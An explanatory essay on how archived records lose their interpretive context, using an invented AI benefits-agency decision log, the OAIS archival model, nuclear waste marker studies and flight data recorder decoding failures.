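# Reading Old AI Decision Logs After Their Context Is Lost

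## What an AI decision log records and what its reader must supply

An AI decision log records an automated system's inputs and outputs, the tools it called, the time of each step and, in some systems, the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. Organisations keep these logs so that a reviewer can later find out why a loan, visa or benefit claim was approved or refused. The reviewer may be an auditor, a judge, a historian or another machine, and may read the log long after the people who ran the system have left.

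Log entries are short because their writers and first readers both know which rules apply, what the codes stand for and which checks the office no longer does. An entry's interpretive context is everything outside the entry that a reader needs to understand it correctly. An office can lose that context even if it preserves the entry, so a reviewer in 2050 may read every character of an entry from 2035 correctly and still misunderstand the decision.

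### An invented entry from 2035

The entry below comes from an imaginary benefits agency that uses an AI agent to handle housing support claims. The agent is a language model that can act through software tools as well as write text.

```
time          2035-02-11T16:42:09Z
agent         elig-4
claim         HS-2207731
inputs        inc 1412 / hh 3 / res B
tool call     lantern.verify -> 04
rule          14(3)(b)
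human check   skipped, per standing instruction
outcome       declined
note          Refusal is proportionate.
hash          7be1...c09a
```

The Z after the time marks Coordinated Universal Time, which a reader in 2050 will probably still know. The reader is less likely to know whether the timestamp records when the agent decided or when the logging software wrote the line, and whether the agency applied the rules in force on the date of the decision or the date of the claim. If the rules changed on 1 February and the claimant applied in January, the reader may need both facts to work out which rules applied.

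`elig-4` could be the fourth version of a model, a model together with its instructions, or the fourth of several identical copies running side by side. The inputs are even less clear. The entry lists an income of 1,412 but doesn't give the currency, whether the figure is before tax, or whether it is weekly or monthly, which would make a large difference to the claimant's circumstances. `hh 3` might mean three people in the household, or household type 3 on a code list. `res B` presumably relates to residence.

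`lantern` is the kind of internal tool name that people outside the organization never hear. The reviewer can guess from `verify` that it checked something, but can't tell whether 04 was a finding (the address does not match) or a fault (the other database did not reply). If it was a fault, the agent turned down a claim because a lookup failed.

Rule 14(3)(b) belongs to a particular version of a particular set of regulations. Legislators renumber rules, so by 2050 a different Rule 14(3)(b) may well cover another subject, and a hurried reviewer would find that one first.

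The log records that a check was skipped but not the instruction behind it. That instruction may have been in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer or operator gives a language model and that users usually do not see), in a settings file, or in an email from a manager to the contractor who set up the agent. It may have covered only small claims, or only the weeks of a backlog. A reviewer who has grown up with compulsory human checks will take "skipped" for misconduct, though skipping a check may have been unremarkable in an office in 2035.

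Even "declined" is uncertain, since a final refusal in one office can be, in another, the status that sends a claim back for more documents. And "proportionate" has a technical sense in law, roughly that a measure goes no further than its aim justifies, besides its loose everyday one. The agency's staff might also have used it to mean that further enquiries would cost more than the sum at stake. (A fuller log might include the model's reasoning trace, the text it wrote while working towards its answer, but how well an outsider can follow such text is a problem in itself.)

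A reviewer who settled all of this would still find it hard to see why anyone thought a refusal without human review was acceptable. That depends on how much the public of 2035 minded money going to the wrong people, compared with the right people going without, and on how far it trusted a machine to weigh the two.

### Five kinds of missing context

Sorted by where an answer would have to come from, the gaps in this entry fall into five kinds.

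| Missing context | Fields that depend on it | Where it was in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules in force | time, rule | Published regulations, in the version for that date |
| The tools and data codes | agent, inputs, tool call | Engineers' documentation and code lists |
| The unlogged instructions | human check | A system prompt, a settings file, an email |
| The meaning of words | outcome, note | The working habits of the staff |
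| The values that made the decision seem right | human check, note | Assumptions that most people shared |

The rows are ordered roughly by how hard the information is to recover, starting with the easiest. An agency publishes its rules, and a careful archive can keep every dated version. Code lists are also written down, but few people outside an engineering team see them. Instructions are written down too, but they last only until somebody overwrites the old system prompt with a new one.

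People may never have written down what their working terms meant, because everyone involved already understood them. What a word or category means to the people who use it can also change over time. This is called semantic drift, and it is hard for a later reader to notice because the word itself looks the same. Values are even harder to recover. A norm is a standard of right or acceptable conduct, written or unwritten, and people tend to write down the unwritten ones only when someone complains of a breach.

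### What the hash protects

The last line of the entry is a hash, which the agency's software computed from the nine lines above it. A hash function turns any string of bits into a short value of fixed length, and changing a single character produces, for practical purposes, a different value. The reviewer runs the same function over those lines and compares the result with the stored hash. A match is strong evidence that nobody has altered the entry since, provided the hash was stored where an intruder could not rewrite it too. The agency also signs the entry digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key vouched for exactly these bits.

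Hashes and signatures protect a record's integrity, meaning that it has not changed since it was written, but they don't help a reader understand it. The hash function processed the characters "14(3)(b)" but not the wording of the rule they refer to. The hash will still match if the agency replaces that rule, retires `lantern` and deletes the standing instruction. A match also doesn't show that the entry is complete, because the hash covers only the fields that the software wrote.

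An agency can also hash its rulebook and code lists, and probably should. The rulebook then explains the entries, and the hash confirms only that the rulebook has not changed. The danger is that readers who see a green tick beside an entry will be more confident in an interpretation of it that nobody has checked.

### The archivists' model

Digital archivists have long treated keeping records unaltered and keeping them understandable as separate jobs. Their common reference is the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a model of what an archive must do to keep digital information usable over the long term. According to Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System*, it grew out of work in the early 1990s at the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), which deals mainly with space agencies' data. The first edition appeared in 2002. The third, which CCSDS issued in December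 2024, is identical to the international standard ISO 14721:2025. OAIS defines a vocabulary and a set of responsibilities, which an archive may meet with any software. Under the third edition, ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), information counts as preserved only if it is "understandable and usable".

The model starts from the observation that data become information only when a reader can interpret them. In a draft of the third edition, CCSDS (2020) gives the example of a printed book in English, which a reader who doesn't know the language can understand only with a dictionary and grammar they can follow. The dictionary and grammar are representation information, the archivists' term for the added information that intended readers need to understand stored data. Structural information covers how bits form characters, numbers and fields, while semantic information covers what those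 characters and numbers mean. CCSDS puts software and written instructions in a leftover category and says the classification is far from complete. In the 2035 entry, structural information lets the reader recover the two digits `04`, but the reader needs a code list to learn what they mean.

Hashes have their own place in the scheme, under the name of fixity information, and the revisers of the standard had to think about what exactly a hash should cover. Earlier editions applied fixity information to the data and their representation information together. Giaretta, Garrett and colleagues (2019), in *OAIS Version 3 Draft Updates*, explain the trouble with this: whenever readers' knowledge changed and the archive adjusted its explanations, the fixity information would have to change as well. The revisers therefore tied it to the data alone, which stay the same whatever readers forget. (The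 explanations still need protection, but they can have hashes of their own.)

A text can also fail an integrity check and still be understood. For example, when an archive converts a text from ASCII to UTF-16, it replaces every 7-bit code with a 16-bit one. CCSDS uses this conversion as an example of a harmless and reversible change. The text reads the same afterward, but the converted file no longer matches the old hash.

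How much explanation an archive must add depends on its readers. OAIS requires each archive to name a designated community, the group of readers for whom it commits to keeping its material understandable, and to work out that group's knowledge base, which is what its members, or the systems that read for them, already know. Those readers must be able to understand the material without special resources that are not widely available, and CCSDS counts "named individuals" among such resources. So if readers can learn what the standing instruction was only by asking the person who ran the claims desk in 2035, the archive has failed, even if that person is available and willing to help.

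Representation information is itself data, and may need explaining in its turn. Suppose that the agency exports its log as a CSV file, a plain-text table with commas between the columns. CCSDS follows the chain for this very format:

1. To read the CSV file, one needs RFC 4180, the specification for how such files form rows and columns.
2. RFC 4180 allows the text to be in ASCII, but the ASCII table is not part of the specification. So one needs the ASCII standard too.
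3. If the archive holds the ASCII standard only as an ASCII file, the reader is stuck. A printed copy gets round this.

The chain may stop wherever the designated community's existing knowledge is enough. For most people today it is very short, because any spreadsheet program will open the file. CCSDS accepts that software can end a chain, as long as the archive records that it relies on the program and monitors whether the program is still practical to use. The archive may also leave a document with another archive it trusts.

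This work produces rows and columns, but doesn't explain the values in them. To learn what `res B` means, a reader must follow the agency's code list to the regulations that define residence. *Representation information*, from Dalhousie Libraries, notes that external registries often hold the general documentation of file formats, while the archive that holds a dataset may have to keep the meanings of its individual fields itself. CCSDS warns against depending on software to preserve these meanings, as an archive would if it kept the agency's old case viewer because it showed staff a phrase in place of `04`. Working software is harder to preserve than documents, and the meanings are mixed up with processing code, which makes it difficult to tell what is missing.

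The point at which an archive can stop explaining also moves. In 2035, OAIS would let an archive whose readers are the agency's own staff attach a note saying that they need no explanation of "standing instruction". By 2050 those staff have gone and the archive has to explain the term, so the added information grows although the entry never changes. CCSDS advises archives to gather whatever information they can on the day they take records in, since finding it later will probably cost more. Its example is the meaning of spreadsheet columns, which is common knowledge now but may not remain so. The published edition keeps this point, according to *What you need to know about the recent updates in OAIS v3* (O'Sullivan, 2025), a post for the software vendor Preservica. The post's example is the TIFF image format, which today's users understand readily but future users may not.

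Even fifteen years could make the invented entry hard to understand, because it is nearly all jargon. The ordinary English of 2035 will still be readable in 2050, but CCSDS regards material for expert readers as a particular risk because jargon, and terms that only seem to be widely understood, may be short-lived.

The third edition also lets archives check whether they are succeeding by setting preservation objectives, which are specific, measurable things a reader should be able to do with the material. One objective for the agency's log might be that a benefits lawyer who never worked there can establish, from the archive alone, which text of rule 14(3)(b) applied and who authorised the missing human check. An archive could run that test in 2040, while there are still people to ask if the lawyer gets stuck.

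Rules, codes, instructions and word meanings all fit somewhere in this scheme once someone has written them down. Values are harder to fit in. An archive can help by storing a parliamentary debate about benefit fraud with the log, but it is hard to say what would make such a file complete.

### Two questions about one decision

Even a reviewer who understands the entry perfectly has to decide whether to judge the decision by the rules of its time or by today's. Reviewers easily switch from one standard to the other without noticing.

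To judge the refusal by the rules of 2035, the reviewer needs historical evidence: the policy in force (the exact version of the written rules that applied at that moment), the standing instruction, the meaning of `04`, and some idea of what people then expected of a careful official. If the record lacks a field that the judgement depends on, the matter may be undecidable. The rules of 2035 may also have conflicted with each other. Suppose the regulations required a human check and a manager told the contractor to switch it off. Then the agent did as its operator wished, but the refusal was improper even by the law of its own day. A reviewer who excuses the refusal because people did things differently in 2035 will miss this.

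A reviewer in 2050 can judge the same refusal by present-day standards but still needs the facts from 2035. Nobody can call the refusal fair or unjust without knowing whether `lantern` found a wrong address or failed to answer.

A reviewer can make two mistakes here. One is to expect a human check in every case, find none, and report that the agency broke its rules, which applies the standards of 2050 but presents the result as a finding about 2035. The other is to establish that the agent followed every rule then in force and close the file, as though that settled whether the claimant was treated justly. Blame and repair need not follow the same standard. It seems fair to judge blame mainly by the rules people could have known. But if the law of 2050 voids any refusal that no human checked, the claimant may be entitled to a fresh decision even though nobody at the agency did anything wrong.

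## Nuclear waste markers and records for distant readers

Engineers who bury radioactive waste know much less about who will read their markers and records than an archive that keeps a benefits agency's log. Some of the waste will stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. US rules for one site in New Mexico cover 10,000 years, although people have been writing for only about 6,000. Since the early 1980s, several groups of experts have studied what such distant readers would need. The most recent group also studied how people lose track of buried waste within a few decades, which is much closer to the gap between 2035 and 2050.

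The usual plan for the most dangerous waste is to seal it in the tunnels of a deep repository, where the packaging and rock should keep people safe without guards or maintenance. But the packaging and rock can't stop someone from drilling into the waste while looking for water or oil, unaware that it is there. Planners call this inadvertent intrusion, and they first turned to markers and records mainly to prevent it.

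### The task force of the early 1980s

In 1981 the US Department of Energy convened the Human Interference Task Force to find ways to make such accidents less likely. Its members worked for two years, mostly on long-term communication. Their 1984 report, the Office of Nuclear Waste Isolation's *Reducing the likelihood of future human activities*, concluded that the right steps could make interference much less likely, perhaps for thousands of years. These steps were permanent markers at the site and records spread widely elsewhere, with several layers of protection against loss, destruction and changes of language.

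The task force also developed the idea of a universal symbol for buried biohazardous waste, which the United States could put on its thousands of non-radioactive waste sites as well. The task force presumably reasoned that people who see a symbol in many places will keep teaching each other what it means.

One of the bolder and better-known ideas from the same years came from Thomas Sebeok, a linguist who advised the task force. He imagined an "atomic priesthood" of experts who would choose their own successors and keep the truth about the site to themselves, while superstition kept everyone else away. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019) retells this history but finds more use in Sebeok's proposal for a relay, in which each generation would plan no more than three generations ahead and ask its successors to update the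 message.

The philosophers Bastide and Fabbri suggested engineering cats that change colour near radiation, along with songs and stories to teach people to move away when a cat changed colour. They saw that the cats would be useless without the songs and stories, because a person who had never heard them would not know that the colour change meant danger.

### The design for New Mexico

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant lies about 655 metres down in beds of salt near Carlsbad, New Mexico, and takes waste from the production of nuclear weapons. Federal rules required the most permanent markers and records practicable. They also let the plant's safety analysts assume that markers would lower the chance of intrusion, though never to zero. Sandia National Laboratories, which did the analysis, therefore needed a marker design and estimates of how well it would work. *Expert Judgment on Markers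 to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes how Sandia obtained both.

An earlier panel had described the societies that might live near the site over the next 10,000 years, some more technically advanced than ours and some much less so. Sandia gave those descriptions to thirteen new experts, including anthropologists, linguists, materials scientists, two astronomers and an illustrator. It divided the experts into two teams, which worked separately.

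Both teams built on a scheme by the anthropologist David Givens, a member of Team B, which sorts messages by how much they ask of a reader:

- Level I: something made by people is here.
- Level II: it is dangerous.
- Level III: what it is, and why, when, where, how and by whom it came to be here.
- Level IV: detailed written records, tables, maps and diagrams.

Team A added a level between III and IV, and assigned the complete official record to archives elsewhere.

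A visitor to Team A's site would first come to huge, jagged banks of earth around an open square. The banks show that people built something, and their shape is supposed to make the place feel unwelcoming. Granite walls stand inside the square, each sheltered by a curved concrete wall. The granite walls give the warning in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Spanish and Navajo, with blank space where a later society can add its own language. Stone slabs in buried rooms hold the fullest account on the site. The entrances are large enough for a person but too small for anyone to remove a whole slab.

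Team B also wanted earth banks around inscribed granite monoliths, with the most detailed information in a structure at the centre. It would scatter small inscribed capsules through the soil so that anyone who ignored the monoliths and dug would find another warning. Its languages included liturgical ones such as Latin and Hebrew.

The levels exist because readers differ in what they can decipher and in what will persuade them. A plain warning may be enough for one society, while a more scientific and inquisitive one may want to know why the site is dangerous before leaving it alone. Every level repeats the same basic warning, so a reader who can't follow the physics can still learn not to dig. The sentences are short and free of idiom to make translation easier. Both teams also added star charts so that a reader could work out how long ago the site closed without knowing our calendar.

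Teams A and B disagreed about pictures. Team B gave pictographs a prominent place, to show how people had built the repository and what could happen to someone who disturbed it. Team A was more doubtful, noting that we can recognise the animals in cave paintings but can't tell what the painters meant by them. It preferred written language and drawings of human faces showing horror and sickness, believing that people everywhere use the same expressions for the same feelings.

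Both teams insisted that the messages be true. Team B's reasons were both moral and practical. If the markers enclosed a much larger area than the waste, somebody would sooner or later drill inside the boundary, find nothing unusual and stop believing the other messages. So Team B marked only the ground directly above the waste.

### How long the experts expected the markers to work

In January 1992 decision analysts helped the teams estimate the probability that their own markers would still exist after a given time and, if so, the probability that people about to dig would interpret them correctly. Team B agreed on a single set of estimates, and the table shows those for people drilling for water. The two middle columns are from Trauth and colleagues, and the last column is the product of those two.

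| Technology of the society, and years after closure | Markers survive | Drillers interpret them correctly, if they survive | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher than today's, 500 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Higher than today's, 2,000 | 85% | 90% | 77% |
| Higher than today's, 10,000 | 85% | 99% | 84% |
| Like today's, 500 | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Like today's, 2,000 | 80% | 85% | 68% |
| Like today's, 10,000 | 60% | 80% | 48% |
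| Lower than today's, 500 | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Lower than today's, 2,000 | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Lower than today's, 10,000 | 40% | 30% | 12% |

Team A's members individually estimated how the markers would fare in a less technical society, and they thought the markers were much more likely to survive than to be understood. Their estimates of the chance that the markers would survive 10,000 years ranged from 60% to 85%. If the markers did survive that long, the estimated chance that people drilling for water would interpret them correctly ranged from 1% to 50%.

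Both teams thought archaeologists and other scientists would be more likely than drillers to read the markers correctly. For a less technical society after 10,000 years, Team B put the chance at 45% for archaeologists and 30% for water drillers. The experts reasoned that researchers could probably consult libraries and archives elsewhere as well as the inscription.

For the far future, every member of Team A thought the markers more likely to survive in a society with low technology than in one with high technology, because an advanced society might remove them. Team B estimated the opposite, with a 40% chance of survival in a low-technology society and 85% in a high-technology one. The two groups of specialists were looking at much the same problem and disagreed about the direction of the effect, so their exact percentages are mostly evidence of what they believed and shouldn't be relied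 on. The teams also declined to estimate whether people who understood the warning would obey it. Team A considered that anyone who digs after understanding the warning is no longer doing so inadvertently.

Sandia relied on judgement because no experiment could show how well markers deter people over such a span. Researchers can still run short tests of how stone weathers and whether people recognise a symbol, and both teams wanted durability and understanding across cultures tested before anyone built the system. Trauth and colleagues list the interpretation of pictures and written messages among the subjects that still needed study. The dispute about pictographs therefore rested on arguments like the one about cave paintings, not on tests of whether people could read pictographs.

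### From one lasting warning to many overlapping records

The Nuclear Energy Agency ran an initiative on the subject from 2011 to April 2018, which brought in archivists, archaeologists, historians and artists as well as waste specialists. Its members compiled a bibliography of more than 200 publications, going back to 1972. Most dealt with either the daily needs of the nuclear industry or a hypothetical distant future. Few covered the time in between, or how to give data enough context for later use.

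The initiative's name joins three words that it uses in particular senses. Records are selected data and information on some medium, with the context they need. Knowledge is the ability to understand and use them. Memory is awareness of past events, people and places, without which nobody would know that the records exist or why anyone made them. A programme that keeps the records and neglects the other two may end up with a full archive that no one consults, or that no one can follow. (Archivists would supply some of the missing knowledge as representation information.)

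The agency's main change was to stop trying to frighten people. The Sandia study is best known for its "Landscape of Thorns", a field of giant spikes, and the words "This place is not a place of honor". The agency objected that such messages treat people of the future only as intruders. They may have good reasons to open a repository, and would then need to know what is in it, how people built it and why they chose to bury the waste. The new aim was to help them make an informed decision about whether to go in.

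This account is a little hard on the Sandia teams. Team A ultimately recommended menacing earthworks, not the thorns, and both teams said they aimed to convey the risk accurately, not to scare people. The ideas the agency valued most, redundancy and a system of parts that refer to one another, also came from their work. The Sandia designs put most of those parts on one patch of desert, while the agency wanted to spread them through society.

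Another source was a Nordic study, also from 1993, which distinguished two ways of reaching distant readers: leaving a message at the site for whoever arrives, and passing information from each generation to the next through archives and other institutions. The study warned that markers alone would not be enough, because they might not last and people might misread them. Institutions can also fail, and the agency recommends using both methods.

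The final report describes 35 mechanisms in nine groups. They include archives, museums, buried markers, time capsules, land-use controls, school and professional education, works of art and international agreements. A country would choose several that differ in medium, location, keeper and expected lifetime, and make each refer to the others. A land register or a marker could then lead somebody to a second copy if a flood destroyed an archive.

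### How people lost track of waste

The initiative also studied 21 landfills and contaminated sites in Switzerland, Germany and the United States, all outside the nuclear industry. In every case people had forgotten the original disposal or lost the details of it, and uncontrolled pollution and an expensive clean-up followed. The knowledge disappeared within decades where no one had set out to preserve it. Technical failure and the physical decay of records mattered least among the causes the Nuclear Energy Agency analysed. More often the records were poor from the start, nobody updated the maps, the people who knew about the site retired, or a company went bankrupt. Some people destroyed records deliberately, to avoid prosecution or out of shame.

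A separate survey found similar losses in the nuclear field. At Hanford, a Washington State site established in 1943 for the project that built the first atomic bombs, workers buried radioactive waste away from the main facilities between 1945 and 1975. They chose a spot that seemed remote at the time so that nobody would dig there by accident, and they left it unmarked to avoid drawing attention to it. Plants covered the ground again. People later came upon the waste while excavating for another purpose. Records of the burial still existed but were inadequate, and the spot's remoteness and lack of markers gave no protection once others had a reason to dig there.

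A case from Hungary is even closer to the problem of the decision log. The operators of a radioactive waste facility had to carry out a new safety assessment to extend its licence. They had data from earlier investigations but lacked the metadata needed to judge its quality. They could not establish which dataset was the original, which figures the earlier assessments had used or how those figures had been processed. They had to repeat some of the sampling and measurements, even though the original figures may well have been good.

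Repeating work can also be dangerous. The initiative asked specialists in dismantling nuclear sites about the effects of lost records and received eleven answers. In one project, staff spent more than a quarter of the total time reconstructing a minimum of critical information, and were exposed to extra radiation while they surveyed the building again.

Regulation does little to prevent this. The agency compared the rules of twelve countries and found that all require operators to keep some records, but none requires anyone to preserve the ability to understand them. The rules focused mostly on compliance, less on whether later readers could access the records, and least on whether they could understand them.

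### A short file and a selected archive

Keeping everything would not work either, because a disposal programme produces far more paper and data than a later reader could search. The initiative therefore developed two new kinds of record.

The Key Information File is a single document that summarises a repository's existence, location and contents for present and future readers without specialist knowledge. An early plan limited it to fewer than about 40 pages of generally readable text. According to *Key Information File for Radioactive Waste Repositories* (2016), a conference paper, its main purpose is to maintain awareness of the site and confidence in the disposal system, so that people are less likely to disturb the site unnecessarily. By 2016, its designers had drafted a format and begun testing it.

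The Set of Essential Records is for readers who need more than a summary. During the repository's working life, staff select records that together should let present and future generations understand the repository and how it performs. An engineer thinking of reopening a tunnel would consult this larger set, while someone who only wanted to know whether a field was safe to drill could stop at the Key Information File.

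The Nuclear Energy Agency expects such records to need continuing work, which it divides among a producer, who identifies the information and makes it explicit; a curator, who keeps it safe and repairs or adapts it as needs change; and a receiver, who has to find and understand it. The agency wants people from many disciplines, and the public, to help prepare the Key Information File, and it regards their participation as a pilot test of whether outsiders can use the information. The test is imperfect because today's outsiders still share most of our context, but a description that confuses them is unlikely to be clearer to later generations.

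The Nuclear Energy Agency (2022) also describes metadata as a way to store context with data, so that people can find, use and update the data and see who produced them, when, where, why and how. Such metadata would have saved the Hungarian operators much of their trouble.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's Expert Group on Awareness Preservation has since continued the programme. *Remembering the Past in the Future* (2025) gives the proceedings of a workshop that the group held with about 85 experts in Dessel, Belgium, in November 2022. They met near a future waste facility, in a visitor centre that the national waste agency had developed with local partnerships and that was itself an example of the programme's approach. Speakers discussed markers, regulations, sound recordings, heritage objects and a magazine for future readers. Participants were given a leaflet to take home, in the hope that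 they would help spread awareness.

### Whether warnings attract people, and whether anyone can test them

A large and mysterious monument might attract the people it is meant to keep away. Two of the four teams on Sandia's earlier panel recommended no markers because of this risk. Team B replied that companies were already mining and drilling for oil in the area, so an unmarked site would be in danger even without curious visitors. The example of Hanford supports this reply. The Nuclear Energy Agency adds that nobody can order later generations to forget something, and that hiding a thing tends to make people want to find it. The agency prefers to inform people, which also helps because visitors who learn what is buried have less reason to dig out of curiosity. A marker might still attract some people, but leaving the site unmarked seems riskier.

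The other objection, that nobody can test a 10,000-year design for 10,000 years, is harder to answer. Any failure will come to light long after the designers have died. The best available reply is to depend less on the original design. With overlapping means of communication, one bad guess need not ruin the system, and in a relay each generation can correct the message while it still understands it. But a relay needs people to keep it going, and the case histories show how easily a change of staff or owner can end it, which is a reason to leave markers at the site as well.

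### From 10,000 years to fifteen

The causes of loss carry over most directly from this work to AI decision logs. Retirements, bankruptcies and out-of-date documents matter for a log that a reviewer reads after fifteen years, though conquest and the death of languages hardly do. The Nuclear Energy Agency found the risk of loss to be especially high when a project ends and its responsibilities pass to another body. For the imaginary benefits agency of 2035, that might be when it replaces `elig-4` or changes the contractor who looks after `lantern`. It should collect the code lists and standing instructions before then, while somebody can still explain them.

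The agency could also arrange its records in levels. The first could be a few pages in plain language explaining what the system decided, who was responsible for it and where the other records are. The second could be a selected set containing the regulations in force at the time, the meanings of the codes and the instruction about human checks. The third could be the complete log. Because some records have been destroyed deliberately, the agency could keep at least one copy with someone whom the contents would not embarrass. Team B's point about honesty also applies. If the agency writes in the summary that a person checked every refusal and the reviewer then finds an entry marked "skipped", the reviewer will have good reason to doubt the rest.

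A log that must stay readable for fifteen years doesn't need granite, star charts or Latin. Repetition also helps a log less than it helps a marker. Someone who understands only a marker's essential message still knows not to dig, but a reviewer needs to know more than that the agency refused a claim. To judge whether the refusal was right, the reviewer needs details such as the meaning of `04`, which repeating "refused" in six languages would not supply.

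Readers closer in time can misread a record without noticing. Anyone who finds a carved monolith in 10,000 years will know that it comes from strangers and needs deciphering, but a reviewer in 2050 will see no such sign in words like "declined" and "proportionate". The nuclear planners gave most of their attention to readers who can't understand a message. Log keepers need to plan at least as much for readers who wrongly think they understand, and it would help to mark the terms that had a special meaning in the office.

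People can, however, test a fifteen-year design against preservation objectives like the one for the benefits lawyer. The agency could start after two years by giving a new employee an old entry and seeing what they get wrong.

The consequences of failure differ too. In all twelve countries that the Nuclear Energy Agency compared, safety analysts must show that a repository will remain safe even if everybody forgets it. The rock has to keep the waste contained, and the records are an extra precaution. A person whose claim was refused in 2035 has no protection beyond the log, and may lose the chance of a fair review if nobody can find out what `04` meant.

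## Flight recorder data and the documents needed to decode it

A flight data recorder, one of an airliner's two "black boxes", stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed and engine temperature. Manufacturers build it to survive impact and fire, so investigators often recover its data intact. But the data are numbers in a code that varies from aircraft to aircraft, and the key is in a separate document that the airline may have lost. Accident investigators have decades of experience with the problem that someone reading `lantern.verify -> 04` in 2050 would face.

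### How the recorder stores a measurement

Flight recorders in the early 1960s scratched five or six measurements onto metal foil. By 2004, new models could store more than 1,000 (Aviation Today, *Say Hello to FRED*). Sensors send their readings to a data acquisition unit, which turns each one into a binary number and passes the numbers to the recorder in a fixed order.

The BEA's *Flight Data Recorder Read-Out*, a May 2005 study by France's air accident investigators, explains the order of the data. The stream is divided into four-second frames, each made up of four one-second subframes. A subframe contains 64, 128, 256 or 512 words, and each word is 12 bits long, so it can hold a value from 0 to 4,095. The first word of each subframe is a known pattern that lets software find its place. Apart from that pattern, and usually a counter, the stream has no labels, so nothing in word 19, for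 example, shows whether it holds airspeed or oil temperature.

The data frame layout is a document that gives, for each parameter (aviation's term for a recorded quantity), the word and bits that hold the value, how often the value appears and the formula that converts it to a physical unit. In the BEA's example, airspeed occupies all 12 bits of word 19 in every subframe, and the reader multiplies the raw value by 0.25006 to get knots.

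Other parameters are harder to find. The aircraft's weight changes slowly, so it may appear only once every 64 seconds, in a word that holds other data the rest of the time. A precise altitude may be stored across parts of two words. Four bits may encode one of sixteen autopilot modes, which a reader can identify only from a table.

### One raw value and two altitudes

Suppose investigators find the bits 100011111100 in the word for altitude. In decimal this is 2,300. The CAA's *Approval, Operational Serviceability and Readout of Aircraft Flight Recorders* (2023), guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, describes two ways of fitting an altitude into 12 bits. Both use steps of 16 feet, but one starts at zero and the other starts far below it to leave room for negative values:

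- Layout A: 16 × 2,300 = 36,800 feet
- Layout B: 16 × 2,300 − 32,752 = 4,048 feet

A jet might be cruising at the first altitude or approaching an airport at the second. If the aircraft used layout B and the investigators decode its data with layout A, they will place it more than 32,000 feet too high even if their arithmetic is correct.

The investigators might not notice the error from a graph, either. Both formulas add 16 feet for each step in the raw value, so the curve has the right shape with either one. The error is visible only where the investigators already know the true altitude. On a runway at sea level, for example, the raw value would be 2,047, which layout B converts to zero and layout A to 32,752 feet.

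### What investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board counted more than 250 data arrangements in use in its 1991 letter to the aviation regulator, *Safety Recommendation A-91-23 and -24*. That was too many for any one agency to keep on file. The manufacturers' documents were unreliable because airlines often changed the arrangement after delivery. The board had to rely on the airlines' own documents, which many airlines did not keep in enough detail.

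One of its examples is USAir flight 5050, a Boeing 737-400 that ran off a runway at La Guardia Airport in New York in September 1989, killing two passengers. USAir read its recorders with an automated process from the recorder's manufacturer, so it didn't have the layout available. The manufacturer supplied a partial list of parameters, the maker of the acquisition unit confirmed it, and the NTSB circulated preliminary data to the parties to the investigation.

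Five days after the accident, fuller documents arrived and the board's laboratory found that some key values were wrong. The recorder's manufacturer had used an initial design specification that differed from the actual one. Nearly five weeks after the accident, Boeing found that the recorder had also stored two parameters that mattered to the investigation, one for the autopilot being off and one for the take-off and go-around mode. Both had been in the data from the start, but neither Boeing nor the board had a complete list of what to look for. In the early confirmation, two companies had agreed on a description that was wrong.

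After an ATR-42 rolled out of control in icing near Detroit in December 1986, the regulator barred the aircraft from flying into forecast icing. The recorder data showed that the cause was how the crew or airline had operated the aircraft, not its design. But the analysis had to wait several days while the manufacturer assembled the documents needed to decode the data and carried them by hand from France. The NTSB thought the restriction might have been avoided if the documents had been available promptly.

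The BEA found the same problem in France. Of the 20 airlines it surveyed, eleven had complete layout documents for their fleets and four had incomplete or partly outdated ones. The other five either left the documents with a contractor or did not know whether they existed. Small and medium-sized airlines accounted for most of the incomplete sets, especially for aircraft that had passed through several owners.

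In one investigation from 2000, the BEA obtained a list showing where each parameter was in the stream, but not the conversion formulas, so it could not analyse the data. In another, the only person at the airline with access to the documents was on holiday. That person returned ten days later and provided a file that the investigators already had, which also lacked the formulas. The contractor who analysed the airline's flights was using a standard layout for similar aircraft, with "good-enough results for most parameters".

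Wrong documents can be worse than failures like these, which at least stop investigators or make them suspicious. In a 1999 case, the documents listed a parameter called "terrain warning" that actually recorded nearly every alert from the ground proximity system. An investigator who trusted the name could have concluded that the crew had ignored a warning about rising ground when the alert was about something else.

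In the BEA's most instructive example, which involved no crash, engines of one type in an airline's fleet repeatedly exceeded their maximum exhaust temperature over one summer. The airline was systematically analysing its recordings during those months and found no excessive values. Then someone noticed by chance that the recorded temperatures were around 700 °C, when a normal take-off should have produced about 950 °C. The airline had a recording, a layout document and a regular programme of analysis, but it missed the problem because the conversion formula was wrong and gave temperatures that were too low.

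### The duty to keep the documents

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, covers these documents in Annex 6 to its founding convention. The 2001 edition, which the BEA quotes, says that documents on parameter locations, conversion equations and calibration should be enough for investigators to read the data in engineering units, such as feet and knots. European Union Regulation 965/2012 requires airlines to keep such documents up to date, and the United Kingdom kept the regulation when it left the EU. The CAA also expects an operator to show that it has the layout and conversion data before an aircraft receives its certificate of airworthiness.

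An airline can keep the documents needed to decode its flight recorder data only if someone supplies them. *Cessna 680, G-CJCC* (2022), by the UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes what followed the branch's investigation of a business jet that became unbalanced in September 2010 when fuel moved between its tanks. In August 2011 the AAIB recommended that European regulators explicitly include decoding documents in the approval of recorder installations. The regulators wrote to design organisations in 2012 and issued further advice in 2015. They changed their certification guidance for large aeroplanes in December 2020, and for large helicopters in June 2021, almost ten years after the recommendation.

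The format of these documents was a separate problem. In 1991 the NTSB set out what they should contain for every parameter, including the word and bits that hold it, its range, whether up or down counts as positive, and the conversion formula. It wanted airlines to use one common format, which the industry body Aeronautical Radio, Inc. (ARINC) was drafting. In 2004 Aviation Today reported that there was still no real standard for storing the information.

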